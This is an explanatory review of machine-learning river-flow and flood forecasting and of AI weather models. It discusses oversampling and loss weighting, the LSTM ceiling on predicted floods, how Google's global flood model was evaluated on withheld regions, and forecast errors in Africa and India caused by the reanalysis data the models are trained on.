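EvoBench singles out a group of basins only if at least two learned models do badly there and the observations are physically plausible. If a river carries more water over the years than falls on its basin as precipitation, for example, the recorded drainage area is probably wrong or the gauge is faulty. The benchmark also checks whether HBV or the National Water Model, the physical model that United States forecasters use, performs acceptably there. If so, the data probably contain the information needed for a better forecast. These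 checks are useful before oversampling because repeating a bad record would only teach the network that record's errors.

The LSTM's low-flow predictions in arid basins were about 63% too high, and it scored lowest in arid and snowy basins. Sun and colleagues therefore tried two changes. The first tripled the loss on each basin's low-flow days (the lowest 30% of its flows). The second sampled arid and snowy basins three times as often during training. They trained on data up to 2010, tested on 2011–2022, and repeated each setup with three random seeds.

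| Training | Arid basins | Snowy basins | All 162 basins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.381 | 0.09 | 0.668 |
| Low-flow days weighted three times | 0.378 | −0.08 | |
| Arid and snowy basins drawn three times as often | 0.473 | 0.28 | 0.668 |

Oversampling raised the score in arid basins by 0.092, more than twice the typical variation between seeds, and did not lower the overall median. The low-flow weighting had almost no effect in arid basins, where low-flow predictions were still 61% too high.

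The two fixes emphasised different examples, so comparing them doesn't show that oversampling works better than loss weighting. Tripling the loss on arid and snowy basins would have changed the training in much the same way as drawing them more often.

The size of the errors may explain why the low-flow weighting failed. Suppose a river carries 0.1 mm a day and the model predicts 0.163 mm. The squared error is about 0.004. If the river carries 10 mm on a flood day and the model predicts 7 mm, the squared error is 9, more than 2,000 times as large. If the training loss uses squared errors, tripling the low-flow value barely changes the total. NSE also squares the errors, so even a clear improvement in low flows might not have raised the score.

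### Six snowy basins and a second test

The improvement in snowy basins, from 0.09 to 0.28, is based on only six basins. Each run's result is a median, which for six basins is the average of the middle two scores. Sun and colleagues say, in discussing another test, that six basins are too few for stable estimates.

Their larger set of 1,139 basins includes 109 snowy and 492 arid basins, but they tried the two fixes only on the smaller set. The overall score didn't change, but it is a median, so forecasts may still have become slightly worse in some of the wetter basins.

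A second experiment gave mixed results. Sun and colleagues moved a five-year test window forward one year at a time, from 2016–2020 to 2020–2024, and trained on all the data before each window. After the first round, they combined the low-flow weighting with oversampling of the groups that had been forecast poorly in the previous round. In another version, they also briefly updated the previous round's network instead of training a new one. The table gives the NSE in arid basins, averaged over the five rounds.

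| Model | No fix | Both fixes | Both fixes, network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.457 | 0.451 | 0.446 |
| GRU | 0.360 | 0.442 | 0.469 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.361 | 0.401 | 0.422 |
| Transformer | 0.043 | 0.038 | −0.017 |

The GRU gained an average of 0.082 from the two fixes over all five rounds. The first round is identical in all three versions, so the average gain over the other four was about 0.10. The LSTM gained nothing. Sun and colleagues note that it already had the best score in arid basins, which may have left less room for improvement. The low-flow weighting may also have cancelled some of the benefit of oversampling, but the experiment always used the two together, so their effects can't be separated.

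Each result comes from a single run, and other choices in the setup also affect the scores. In a separate set of rolling tests without any fix, the LSTM scored 0.410 in arid basins, 0.047 lower than in the earlier set without a fix. The main difference was how the researchers scaled the inputs. They recomputed the averages and standard deviations for each round in one set and kept those from the first round in the other. The gap in scores is about half the gain from oversampling in the first experiment.

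All of these scores are for basins in the training set. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the cluster holdout with oversampling, so their results are not direct evidence that oversampling would help at ungauged basins. It might help if the network learns more about how dry land responds to rain. But networks can use attributes to identify individual basins, so training three times as often on the same six snowy basins may mostly teach the network about those six.

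### Why the effect of weighting can fade

Large networks can sometimes fit every training example, and weighting some examples more heavily then has little influence on the final result. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect largely disappeared after enough passes through the data.

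A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing some of the cat or dog images had a lasting effect, but weighting the remaining ones to compensate did not.

Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for squared errors, which is closer to the river problem. For linear models and very wide networks trained until they fit their data exactly, weighting the training examples leads to essentially the same model as not weighting them, under some technical conditions.

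In a linear model, each training example pushes the parameters in a fixed direction, and its weight affects only how far they move at each step. Only one set of parameters that can be reached by moving in these directions fits every example, so training ends there whatever the weights are. A penalty on large parameters doesn't change this much unless it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

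In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied training before that point. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, the network could separate the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weighting, it was improving on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network learns the difference between the common digits about √10 (3.2) times as fast as the difference between the rare ones. Suitable weights make the two speeds equal, but the end result is the same with or without them.

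Sun and colleagues trained every network for a single pass through the data, so weighting had a good chance of making a difference. The proof by Zhai and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because the LSTM almost certainly didn't fit its training data exactly. The 162 basins supply well over a million daily flows, and errors in the rainfall data alone would prevent a perfect match. But hydrologists often train for 20 or 30 passes, and the gain in arid basins might then be smaller if part of it came from learning about those basins sooner. Repeating the experiment with longer training would settle this.

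### A ceiling on predicted floods

Weighting also doesn't remove a limit built into the usual LSTM. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive it from the last two steps of the calculation. The LSTM's output is a list of numbers h, each between −1 and 1, because each is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights w and adds a constant b, called the bias (not the same thing as a forecast's bias):

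predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

The prediction can never exceed b plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, a network with two outputs, weights of 3 and −2, and b = 1 cannot predict more than 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 mm a day, a limit it approaches when h₁ is close to 1 and h₂ is close to −1. If the river rises to 10 mm a day, the forecast will be at least 4 mm too low, however much rain is in the input.

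Training can raise the ceiling because the network learns these output weights, which are different from the weights a modeller gives to groups of basins in the loss. More varied training data tend to raise it, because the network has to reproduce larger floods. Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 United States basins and found only 10 daily flows above its ceiling in the test period. When they trained a separate LSTM for each basin, more than 6,000 flows were above the ceiling of the basin's own network.

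The ceiling on an LSTM's predictions can still be far too low. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained five LSTMs on 196 Swiss basins. The average ceiling was 73 mm a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm. That flood appeared 20 times in training, once in each pass through the data, but only 66 training days, about 0.01% of the total, were above 73 mm.

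The researchers then replaced the rainfall on some wet days with the heavy rainfall that engineers use to design dams and drains. The networks never predicted more than 60 mm of flow a day, even with an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. In the three events with the highest flows, a once-in-300-years storm brought 39% more rain than a once-in-50-years storm, but the LSTMs predicted only 6% more flow. A δHBV hybrid model predicted 51% more. Hydrologists would expect the flow to rise at least in proportion to the rain, because saturated ground absorbs less of it.

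The networks' predictions stayed below even their own ceiling because the output numbers never all reached their limits at the same time. During one-day storms, the input gate often kept much of the extra rain out of the memory. A larger network trained on both Swiss and United States basins had a ceiling of 194 mm but predicted no more than 110 mm in the storm experiment.

Baste and colleagues also tried a loss equal to the average squared error plus 0.2 times the largest squared error, so that the worst miss counted extra. The ceiling rose from 73 to 101 mm, but the highest predictions did not rise to match. The median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Part of this fall may be because the new loss, unlike the original, did not scale each basin's errors by how variable its flow was.

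### Why peak-day forecasts are too low

In EvoBench, the learned models predicted 27 to 44% too little flow on peak days, when a river was above its 99th percentile. The LSTM's forecasts were about a third too low. Its linear output layer means it must have a ceiling, but Sun and colleagues don't report how high that is, so it's unclear whether the ceiling caused the low forecasts.

The ceiling probably explains little of this shortfall. Peak days make up about 1% of the record, or three or four days a year for each river. Flows above the ceiling were about a hundred times rarer than peak days in the Swiss training data, and rarer still in the 531 United States basins. HBV has no such ceiling, yet its predictions were 37% too low on the same peak days. The National Water Model's predictions were only 13% too low, so better flood forecasts are possible, although its developers may have tuned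 it on some of the test years.

Squared-error training causes some of the shortfall by itself. Suppose the same weather data lead to a flow of 10 mm half the time and 20 mm the other half, perhaps because the rain gauges missed part of the storm. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 15 mm. That prediction is 25% too low on the 20 mm days, which are the only ones included in a test restricted to peak days.

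Tripling the weight of the 20 mm days would raise the best prediction to (10 + 3 × 20)/4 = 17.5 mm. The forecast would then be only 12.5% too low on peak days, but 75% too high on the other days. Giving more weight to dry basins is different, because a flexible network can identify a dry basin in advance but can't distinguish which of two identical-looking storms will produce the larger flood. Someone who issues flood warnings may reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer floods, but the same change would make estimates of a river's annual flow worse.

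Resampling can similarly shift the balance of training toward high flows. In *Resampling and ensemble techniques for improving ANN-based high-flow forecast accuracy*, Snieder, Abogadil and Khan (2021) note that networks predict the size and timing of high flows poorly because such flows are so rare in the records. Training less often on typical flows and more often on high flows improved their high-flow forecasts. Resampling combines easily with an ensemble, since each member can train on a different selection of days.

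### New basins or more of the same

Oversampling repeats records that the modeller already has. Two of the same researchers later studied which records are worth having. In *A diversity-centric strategy for the selection of spatio-temporal training data*, Snieder and Khan (2025) sorted Canadian basins by their attributes into two clusters, one mainly high in the Rocky Mountains and the other mostly at lower elevations. They trained an LSTM on 32 basins from one cluster, then added 32 more from either the same cluster or the other one. They always scored the model on the original 32.

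Adding basins from the other cluster helped more than adding basins from the same one, whichever cluster training started with. This is surprising, because one would expect mountain rivers to be most useful for predicting other mountain rivers. Snieder and Khan suggest that similar basins mostly repeat what the network has already learned. Dissimilar basins might also reduce overfitting, but a smaller network should do that too, and shrinking the network did not improve forecasts by a comparable amount.

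The evidence for this preference is mixed. When Snieder and Khan started with only four basins and added four at a time, the first addition helped most when it came from the same cluster, but after that neither cluster was clearly better. Kratzert and colleagues found that networks trained on groups of similar basins did better than networks trained on random groups of about the same size. However, they tested each network on the basins it had trained on, and they note that their analysis doesn't account for the value of variety in ungauged basins. None of the networks trained on smaller groups did as well on average as one trained on all 531 basins.

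Snieder and Khan also tested how much training data they could leave out. For each of 64 rivers, they grouped the days by flow, by how fast the flow was changing and by season, then took an equal number from each group. Training on half of the days, chosen this way, worked as well as training on all of them. Training on a random half worked much worse, and a quarter was too little even with careful selection. But when they started from 128 basins and dropped a quarter or a half of them, accuracy fell, even when they chose the remaining basins for variety.

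A basin is harder to replace than a day because it supplies only one combination of attributes, however long its record. This suggests that a few years of measurements from an unfamiliar kind of basin could be worth more than another decade from a familiar one. The Canadian experiments don't establish this for ungauged regions, because the networks were tested on gauged basins and received each river's recent flow as an input, which makes forecasts one to three days ahead much easier.

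## A global flood model tested on continents it had not seen

If records from unfamiliar kinds of basin are the most valuable, a modeller could collect records from all over the world, and Google has gone a long way towards doing so. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2024) describes a single network trained on records from 5,680 river gauges. Google built a system on it that issues free forecasts in more than 80 countries. Google has since replaced the model, so the scores don't describe the current system. The tests are still useful, because the researchers withheld whole continents and climate zones and tried to predict where the forecasts would be reliable.

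### One network for the world's gauges

The gauged basins range from 2 km² to 4.7 million km² and together supply about 152,000 years of data. The model consists of two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, processes the past 365 days of weather. A small network converts the encoder's final memory into a starting memory for the second LSTM, the decoder, which uses the weather forecast to predict the river's flow up to seven days ahead. The model takes no flow measurements as inputs, so it can run on any river.

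For each day, the network predicts a probability distribution over possible flows. Nearing and colleagues took the median of that distribution and averaged the medians from three separately trained copies of the network. The main remedy for scarce local data, though, is the amount and variety of the training data.

For the main scores, the researchers divided the gauges into ten random groups, withheld one group at a time, and also tested on years missing from training. They compared the results with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, which feeds weather data into a conventional hydrological model. Recalibrating GloFAS for every withheld group would have taken too much computing time, so they kept its existing calibration. GloFAS therefore had an advantage, because it had already been fitted to flow records at 1,144 of the 4,089 gauges in the comparison.

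### Counting floods

Hydrologists describe the size of a flood by its return period. A five-year flood is a flow that the river has a one-in-five chance of exceeding in any given year, so a 40-year record should contain about eight of them.

Precision is the share of a model's flood warnings that were right, and recall is the share of actual floods that the model predicted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

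Suppose a river had eight five-year floods and the model predicted six floods, three of which happened. Precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/8 = 0.375, and F1 is 0.43. F1 is low for a model that misses most floods, even if it never gives a false warning, and also for one that predicts a flood every week.

Nearing and colleagues compared the F1 scores of the two systems at each gauge, using same-day estimates of flow.

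| Return period | Gauges where the AI model was better | Gauges where it was better or level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 65% |
| 2 years | 70% | 73% |
| 5 years | 60% | 73% |
| 10 years | 49% | 76% |

Ties are common for ten-year floods because a record contains only a few such floods. For floods with return periods of up to five years, the AI model's forecasts five days ahead were also about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates.

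The scores varied a lot between continents. For five-year floods, the AI model's mean F1 was 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific but only 0.21 in South America. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.21 means that the model misses about four floods in five and that about four warnings in five are false. GloFAS did worse still in South America, at 0.15. In Africa, the AI model had no significant advantage for one-year floods, although it did for rarer ones. In Asia, it had no significant advantage for five-year or ten-year floods. (The study treats Asia as one group, so its averages don't show how the model did in South Asia.)

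### A stricter count

These scores depend on how Nearing and colleagues defined a correct warning. They computed the flood threshold separately for the model and for the river, and they accepted a prediction within two days of the real flood.

If the model and the river each have their own flood threshold, a steady bias in the model does not count as an error. Suppose a river's five-year flood is 100 m³ per second and the model's flows are always 30% too low, so the model's five-year flood is 70. When the river reaches 110, the model predicts 77, which is a correct warning by the model's threshold but a miss by the river's. In an ungauged basin, the model's threshold is the only one available, so there is a practical case for using it. But someone who needs to know whether the water will reach a particular bridge needs the actual flow.

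Li, Razavi and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the ensembles, counted the floods again in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (2026). They set flood thresholds from observed flows and counted a prediction as correct only if it fell on the right day. The same-day rule alone cut the median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20. They also pooled the rarest floods from all basins, because few rivers have recorded even one 100-year flood. Under both stricter rules, the model predicted about one in twenty of the 50-year floods, and only 2% of its warnings for them were right. Li and colleagues conclude that the model was not ready for use in evacuation decisions.

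However, the same-day rule may be too harsh. Duku (2025), in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions*, points out that Google's released data are dated one day late. If the same-day count didn't correct for this, it compared every prediction with the wrong day, an error the two-day window would have hidden.

The effect of the thresholds also differs between models. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) trained another global LSTM at ECMWF, the European weather centre that runs GloFAS. For five-year floods under a same-day rule, AIFL had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.14 with its own thresholds, compared with 0.37 and 0.35 with thresholds from observed flows. Observed thresholds therefore raised its F1 from about 0.25 to 0.36, whereas they mostly lowered F1 for Google's model. Neither model is dependable for rare floods with either set of thresholds,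 and AIFL detected none of the 20-year floods with either set.

Duku compared a new hybrid model with Google's model and GloFAS at 470 gauges in Africa and South America. The hybrid did best, even under the same-day rule. But the hybrid had trained on gauges from these continents and on most of the test years, and the Google predictions also came from a version trained on all of that model's gauges, so the results don't show which model would do best on an ungauged river.

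*Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* (Kuipers, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) checked both systems' forecasts in Mali against river measurements and reports of flood damage, including newspaper articles. The two systems showed similar skill in areas that flood often. Damage reports can be useful where there are no gauges, but a correct warning looks false if nobody reported the flood, and the researchers say the quality of the reports limited their assessment.

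### Withholding continents, climates and rivers

In a random holdout, most withheld gauges are still near gauges used in training, and some of these neighbours measure nearly the same water. Taccari and colleagues removed 2,007 near-duplicates from Caravan, an open collection of 22,371 gauges.

Nearing and colleagues therefore ran three harder tests:

- The first divided the gauges into eight groups of separate river systems, so that no river system had gauges in both training and test data.
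- The second withheld each of 13 climate zones in turn.
- The third withheld each of six continents, which removes all nearby gauges but may leave similar climates elsewhere in training.

The paper plots the scores from these tests as curves without listing the numbers. The only result it describes in words is that GloFAS performed similarly to the AI model on certain metrics when whole climate zones were missing from the AI model's training. So at least part of the AI model's advantage depended on having gauges in the same climate. The comparison was uneven because GloFAS had kept its own calibration gauges, but a forecaster choosing between the two for a poorly gauged climate may face much the same situation.

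The curves show general scores such as NSE and KGE. The claims about floods are based on F1 scores, which come only from the random holdout. The study therefore doesn't show how many floods the model would detect on a continent where it had no training gauges.

In *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*, Feng, Beck and colleagues report a similar test of an LSTM and δHBV, the hybrid with a built-in water balance, using 3,753 basins around the world. They withheld random basins, all of Europe, or all of South America from training.

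| Test | Median KGE, LSTM | Median KGE, δHBV |
|---|---|---|
| Known basins, other years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random holdout | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Europe withheld | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| South America withheld | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Under the random holdout, both models scored far higher than Beck and colleagues' conventional model, which scored 0.46. No such comparison exists for withheld continents.

The rows cover different basins, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.52 isn't exactly the effect of withholding Europe. South American rivers were also hard to predict when they were in the training data. Still, the models' ranking reversed, as it had in the United States: the LSTM was better when the test basins had neighbours in the training data, but δHBV was better when a continent was missing. The difference between the models was statistically significant in Europe. In South America it was only 0.03, and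 a median of 0.31 is poor for either model.

The δHBV score for South America comes from a version with constant parameters. A version that could change two of them daily did worse there, although daily parameters had helped slightly in the US regions withheld from training. Feng and colleagues suspect that the more flexible version overfitted, which seems plausible when the new region is so different from the training data.

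### Where the water balance lacks a process

δHBV's weak spots on the world map mostly match processes that its equations leave out. In polar basins used in training, the LSTM had a median KGE of 0.81 and δHBV only 0.62. In cold basins, the scores were 0.78 and 0.71. HBV has no glaciers or frozen soil. A glacier can feed a river through a warm, dry month, and an LSTM can learn that link between temperature and flow, while HBV has no store of ice to melt.

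Snow adds to the problem because wind blows it past the gauges, which then record too little of it. An LSTM can learn to correct for this more easily than δHBV can.

Both models did badly in arid basins. A short, violent storm can cause a flash flood, but daily data spread its rain over 24 hours. HBV's lowest groundwater store releases a fixed share of its water each day, so it never runs completely dry, although many desert rivers do. HBV also leaves out dams and irrigation, which dry regions often have. Feng and colleagues think this omission may explain poor results in a heavily farmed part of Brazil.

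These are reasons to look at the processes in a region before choosing δHBV. The model's advantage on withheld continents applies to the typical basin and may not extend to glacier-fed or dammed rivers.

### Predicting where a forecast will be reliable

If accuracy depends on climate and terrain, basin attributes might be enough to predict it where there is no gauge. Nearing and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether the AI model's F1 at a gauge would be above or below the worldwide mean. It was right about 73% of the time, compared with 71% for a similar classifier for GloFAS.

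The most useful attributes were the basin's area, its elevation, and two measures of evaporation, which indicate how dry the basin is. The AI model tended to do better in small basins and in humid ones. Size may matter partly because the model averages the weather over the whole basin. This loses little information in a small basin, but in a very large one, water from a storm near the source may take weeks to reach the gauge, while water from a storm near the gauge arrives the same day.

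A second classifier predicted, with little success, which of the two systems would do better in a given basin. It usually predicted that the AI model would, and did so in 68% of the basins where GloFAS was better.

The first result is a rough guide for a forecaster without a gauge, who has more reason for caution in a large, dry basin than in a small, wet one. But the classifier is wrong about one basin in four, and a forecast can be "above average" and still poor, because the average model misses most five-year floods. The second result lets the forecaster choose the system that more often performs better, but doesn't show whether a particular river is an exception.

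The researchers used a related random forest to map expected F1 scores for 1.03 million basins. They trained it on scores from the random holdout, where most basins had neighbours in the flood model's training data. For a region with no gauges, it is therefore likely to predict roughly the score the flood model would get if the region had some. Including each basin's distance from the training data might help, but only if the relation between distance and accuracy also held in the new region.

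### Three times as many gauges

Google's newer model offers a more direct test of whether extra data help. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes a training set of nearly 16,000 gauges, about three times as many as before. The model's new design also lets it keep working when one of its weather sources is missing, and it receives forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model. The flood model now runs Google's public Flood Hub, according to *The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026).

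*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new models at about 1,220 basins from 2016 to 2023. It also tested the new model without GraphCast, to separate the effect of better weather forecasts from the effect of the other changes.

The new design and the extra gauges raised the NSE at every lead time where the test gauges were in the training data, but brought no improvement in ungauged basins. Seven days ahead, the median NSE in ungauged basins was 0.37 for both the old model and the new one without GraphCast. Adding GraphCast raised it to 0.48, and raised the seven-day score in gauged basins from 0.50 to 0.64.

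The gain in warning time was just as uneven. In gauged basins, the new model's forecasts six days ahead were about as accurate as the old model's same-day estimates. In ungauged basins, the new model's forecasts were about as accurate as the old model's same-day estimates only up to one day ahead.

This suggests that more gauges elsewhere may not solve the problem. It doesn't prove that they are useless, since Cohen and colleagues changed the design and the training data together, and one change may have offset the other. They also tested the old model on ten random holdout splits but the new one on a single split.

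The location of the extra gauges may matter more than their number. Most came from Caravan. The national collections that Taccari and colleagues list from it cover countries such as the United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark, Australia, Brazil and Chile, but none in Africa or South Asia. Caravan also includes gauges from a worldwide archive, but Google's first model had already trained on that archive. If most new gauges stand near old ones, they add little variety and may improve the network's fit in those regions without helping much in the missing ones.

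AIFL was first trained on 40 years of reanalysis from 18,588 basins, then adjusted using four years of weather forecasts from 2,010 basins. Compared with training on the smaller set alone, adding this first stage raised the median KGE only from 0.645 to 0.663. The average gain was larger, at 0.084, because forecasts improved most in the basins where they had been worst. Extra data can therefore prevent some bad failures even if the median hardly changes. However, all of these test basins had gauges in the training data, so the benefit may not extend to ungauged ones.

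Cohen and colleagues found that the new model improved least in ungauged basins with large areas of lakes and reservoirs. This is consistent with relationship shift, because even with data from thousands of gauges elsewhere, a model can't learn when the operator of a particular dam will open the gates. It might learn this from a few years of flow records below that dam.

### Where the gauges are

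Hydrologists measure the flow in only a few percent of the world's basins. Across 117 countries, Nearing and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between total national income and the number of years of daily flow data in the worldwide archive, both on logarithmic scales. Part of this reflects size, because large countries tend to have both large economies and many rivers. But gauges also cost money to build and maintain, and a country has to share its records before anyone abroad can train models on them. Almost 90% of the 1.8 billion people exposed to floods live in low- and middle-income countries.

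Recent records are even scarcer. Only 2,003 of AIFL's 18,588 basins had continuous measurements for its test period of 2021 to 2024, largely because the datasets that make up Caravan have not been updated. Taccari and colleagues decided against withholding regions partly because too few gauges would have remained for a representative test. Even at gauges in its training data, AIFL had its lowest median score and widest spread in Africa.

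Researchers can withhold a continent's flow records only if it has river gauges, so the test is a poor guide to places that have none. When Feng and colleagues withheld Europe's flow records, they still had good rainfall data for Europe, which draw partly on its many rain gauges. A region without river gauges often has few rain gauges as well. Taccari and colleagues found that rainfall in ECMWF's reanalysis and forecasts matched best in North America and Europe and differed most in Africa and South America. A network moved to Africa or South America may therefore encounter unfamiliar errors in its weather inputs as well as unfamiliar rivers.

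The training data also include basins similar to Europe's. About 80% of the basins in the global δHBV study have temperate or cold climates, and only 3% are arid. A network trained without Europe can still learn from similar basins in North America, but for a dry part of Africa it would have few comparable basins to learn from. The score of 0.58 for Europe therefore probably overstates how well a network would perform in such a region.

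The South American score has a different flaw. Feng and colleagues found unrealistic flow records at some stations there, perhaps because of processing errors. Correct forecasts score badly when compared with wrong measurements, so the score of 0.31 may somewhat understate how well the models perform in South America.

Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* acknowledges that a lack of data to check the model still limits where Google can offer forecasts. In 2026 Google also released code that lets national agencies train the model on their own records without sharing them. Google gives the example of the Czech weather and water service, which tested the model and found its forecasts comparable to those of conventional models fitted to local rivers. An agency with even a few unpublished records could run the same check and would learn more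 about its own rivers than it could from a score on another continent.

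## AI weather models in Africa, South Asia and the tropics

Google's flood model had few or no training gauges in many of the regions where people most need it. Global AI weather models, by contrast, train on data that covers every region, including all of Africa. GraphCast, the Google DeepMind model whose forecasts now feed the flood model, trained on a record of the weather from 1979 to 2017 at every point of a worldwide grid. But where weather stations are scarce, much of this record is the output of a physical model, and researchers usually test the AI forecasts against the same kind of record.

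### Learning from a reconstruction of the weather

The record is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physical model. Most AI weather models train on one called ERA5, from the European weather centre ECMWF. To produce it, a physical model makes a short forecast, the software moves that forecast towards the available observations, and the next short forecast starts from the corrected state. For a single temperature, the correction is roughly

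reanalysis = short forecast + k × (observation − short forecast)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and is larger where observations are plentiful. Suppose the physical model runs 2°C too cold over a range of hills. If many stations there make k equal to 0.8, the reanalysis is only 0.4°C too cold. If there are no stations nearby, k is close to 0 and nearly the whole error stays.

Rainfall is a harder case. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that observations directly correct ERA5's temperature and pressure, while the physical model generates most of its rainfall. An AI system trained on ERA5 rainfall therefore becomes a "model-of-a-model". They cite research that found that ERA5 agrees less well with observations in South America, Central Africa and Southeast Asia, and that it has temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands.

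GraphCast uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then repeats this with its own predictions. It is trained to match the reanalysis, so if the reanalysis is 2°C too cold over the hills, the best possible forecast by that standard is also 2°C too cold. If GraphCast typically misses the reanalysis by 1°C, in either direction, its error is 1°C when tested against the reanalysis but √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2°C, when tested against a thermometer.

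Oversampling regions with little data is unlikely to fix the poor forecasts there. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss for GraphCast that weights each grid cell by its area, regardless of how many stations it contains. A square kilometre of the Congo Basin therefore gets the same weight as one of Germany, although places with more changeable weather may still influence training more because their errors are larger. Mozaffari and colleagues argue instead that training favours regions with dense data. Training more often on Africa would mostly teach GraphCast to copy the African reanalysis more closely, including its mistakes.

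The choice of reference data matters a great deal for extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ERA5 with the analysis that ECMWF uses to start its daily forecasts. A record was counted whenever the temperature at a land grid point in 2022 exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same month and hour. ERA5 had about 623,000 records and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. In a separate comparison for 2020, a version of the AI model GenCast trained on ERA5 clearly beat ECMWF's physical forecasts when ERA5 was the reference, but came last when the reference was the operational analysis.

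### Checking the forecasts against stations

Russo (2026) describes an evaluation of GraphCast by Ciira wa Maina's team at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya. The team compared the model's forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations across Africa and found rainfall and temperature errors about twice as large as is typical in Europe. Wa Maina attributes the errors to ERA5, which does not always capture local African weather. The underlying conference paper (Ligawa, Kaburia and wa Maina, 2025) presents a data pipeline for regional forecasting in Africa.

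That may be right, but a twofold difference from typical European errors doesn't establish it. Even an equally good model makes larger errors in millimetres where rain is heavier. The temperature difference is harder to explain. According to *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), both AI and physical models normally make larger temperature errors in the mid-latitudes than in the tropics, because mid-latitude weather varies more, so one would expect smaller errors in most of Africa than in Europe. That paper compared forecasts with ERA5, whereas wa Maina's team compared them with station measurements, so the contrast could arise because comparison with ERA5 understates errors in Africa. It could also arise because the African stations are less reliable, or stand in valleys too narrow for GraphCast's grid of about 25 km. The team's *Weather Monitoring* project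 page describes a network of nearly 800 African stations that still has large gaps.

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, ran seven AI models over India for 2022 and compared their temperature and wind forecasts with both ERA5 and observations from 458 India Meteorological Department stations. Average errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Six of the models came closest to ERA5, while Aurora, which was trained on sixteen datasets, came closest to ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts.

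Some of that 15 to 45% would appear in any region, because a thermometer measures one spot and a model predicts the average over a grid cell. The figure measures how much testing against reanalysis overstates the models' accuracy in India. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the test in Europe, so we can't tell whether the overstatement is larger in India than elsewhere.

They also checked day-ahead rainfall from GraphCast, GenCast and ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, during the monsoon. All three followed the national total well through the season. Locally, they predicted too much light rain and too few days with more than 50 mm, and they missed extreme rain in the southern state of Kerala in late July 2022. The spread of light and heavy days in their forecasts closely resembled that in ERA5, which takes in no rainfall measurements from India. (Rain gauges have faults of their own. They can miss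 rain in strong wind, which may be why the models looked slightly too wet overall.)

### Is tropical weather just harder to predict?

Physical models also do worse in the tropics, even though they don't learn from a reanalysis, and this is the main objection to blaming the training data. Keane, Parker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications for Forecasting* that the Earth's rotation organises mid-latitude weather into systems thousands of kilometres across that last for days. Near the equator this effect is weak, and much of the rain comes from storms tens of kilometres across that develop within hours.

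They tested three physical models and two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, on rainfall over tropical Africa and over Europe, using satellite-based estimates as the reference. Their score compares the fraction of an area where a model predicts heavy rain (F) with the fraction where it fell (O):

score = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / Σ(F² + O²)

A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that places a storm 50 km from where it occurred counts as a complete miss on a fine grid, but can score well over an area a few hundred kilometres wide.

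All five models did better over Europe than over tropical Africa for the first few days, but this reversed beyond about five to seven days. At that range, slow changes in conditions such as ocean temperature allow forecasts of broadly wet or dry spells over tropical Africa. The AI models showed nearly the same pattern as the physical ones, which Keane and colleagues take as strong evidence that the difference comes from the atmosphere.

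The study by Keane and colleagues is good evidence about the timing and position of rain. It is weaker evidence about the amount, because they defined heavy rain separately for each model, as the wettest 10% of that model's days at each place. A model that always predicts half the true rainfall is not penalised under this rule, yet an AI model trained on a flawed reanalysis would be expected to learn wrong amounts. All the models also start from an analysis that includes few African observations. Keane and colleagues point to an experiment in West Africa in which extra observations improved ECMWF's starting state, but the benefit to the forecast disappeared after 24 hours. Scarce observations at the start of a forecast are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

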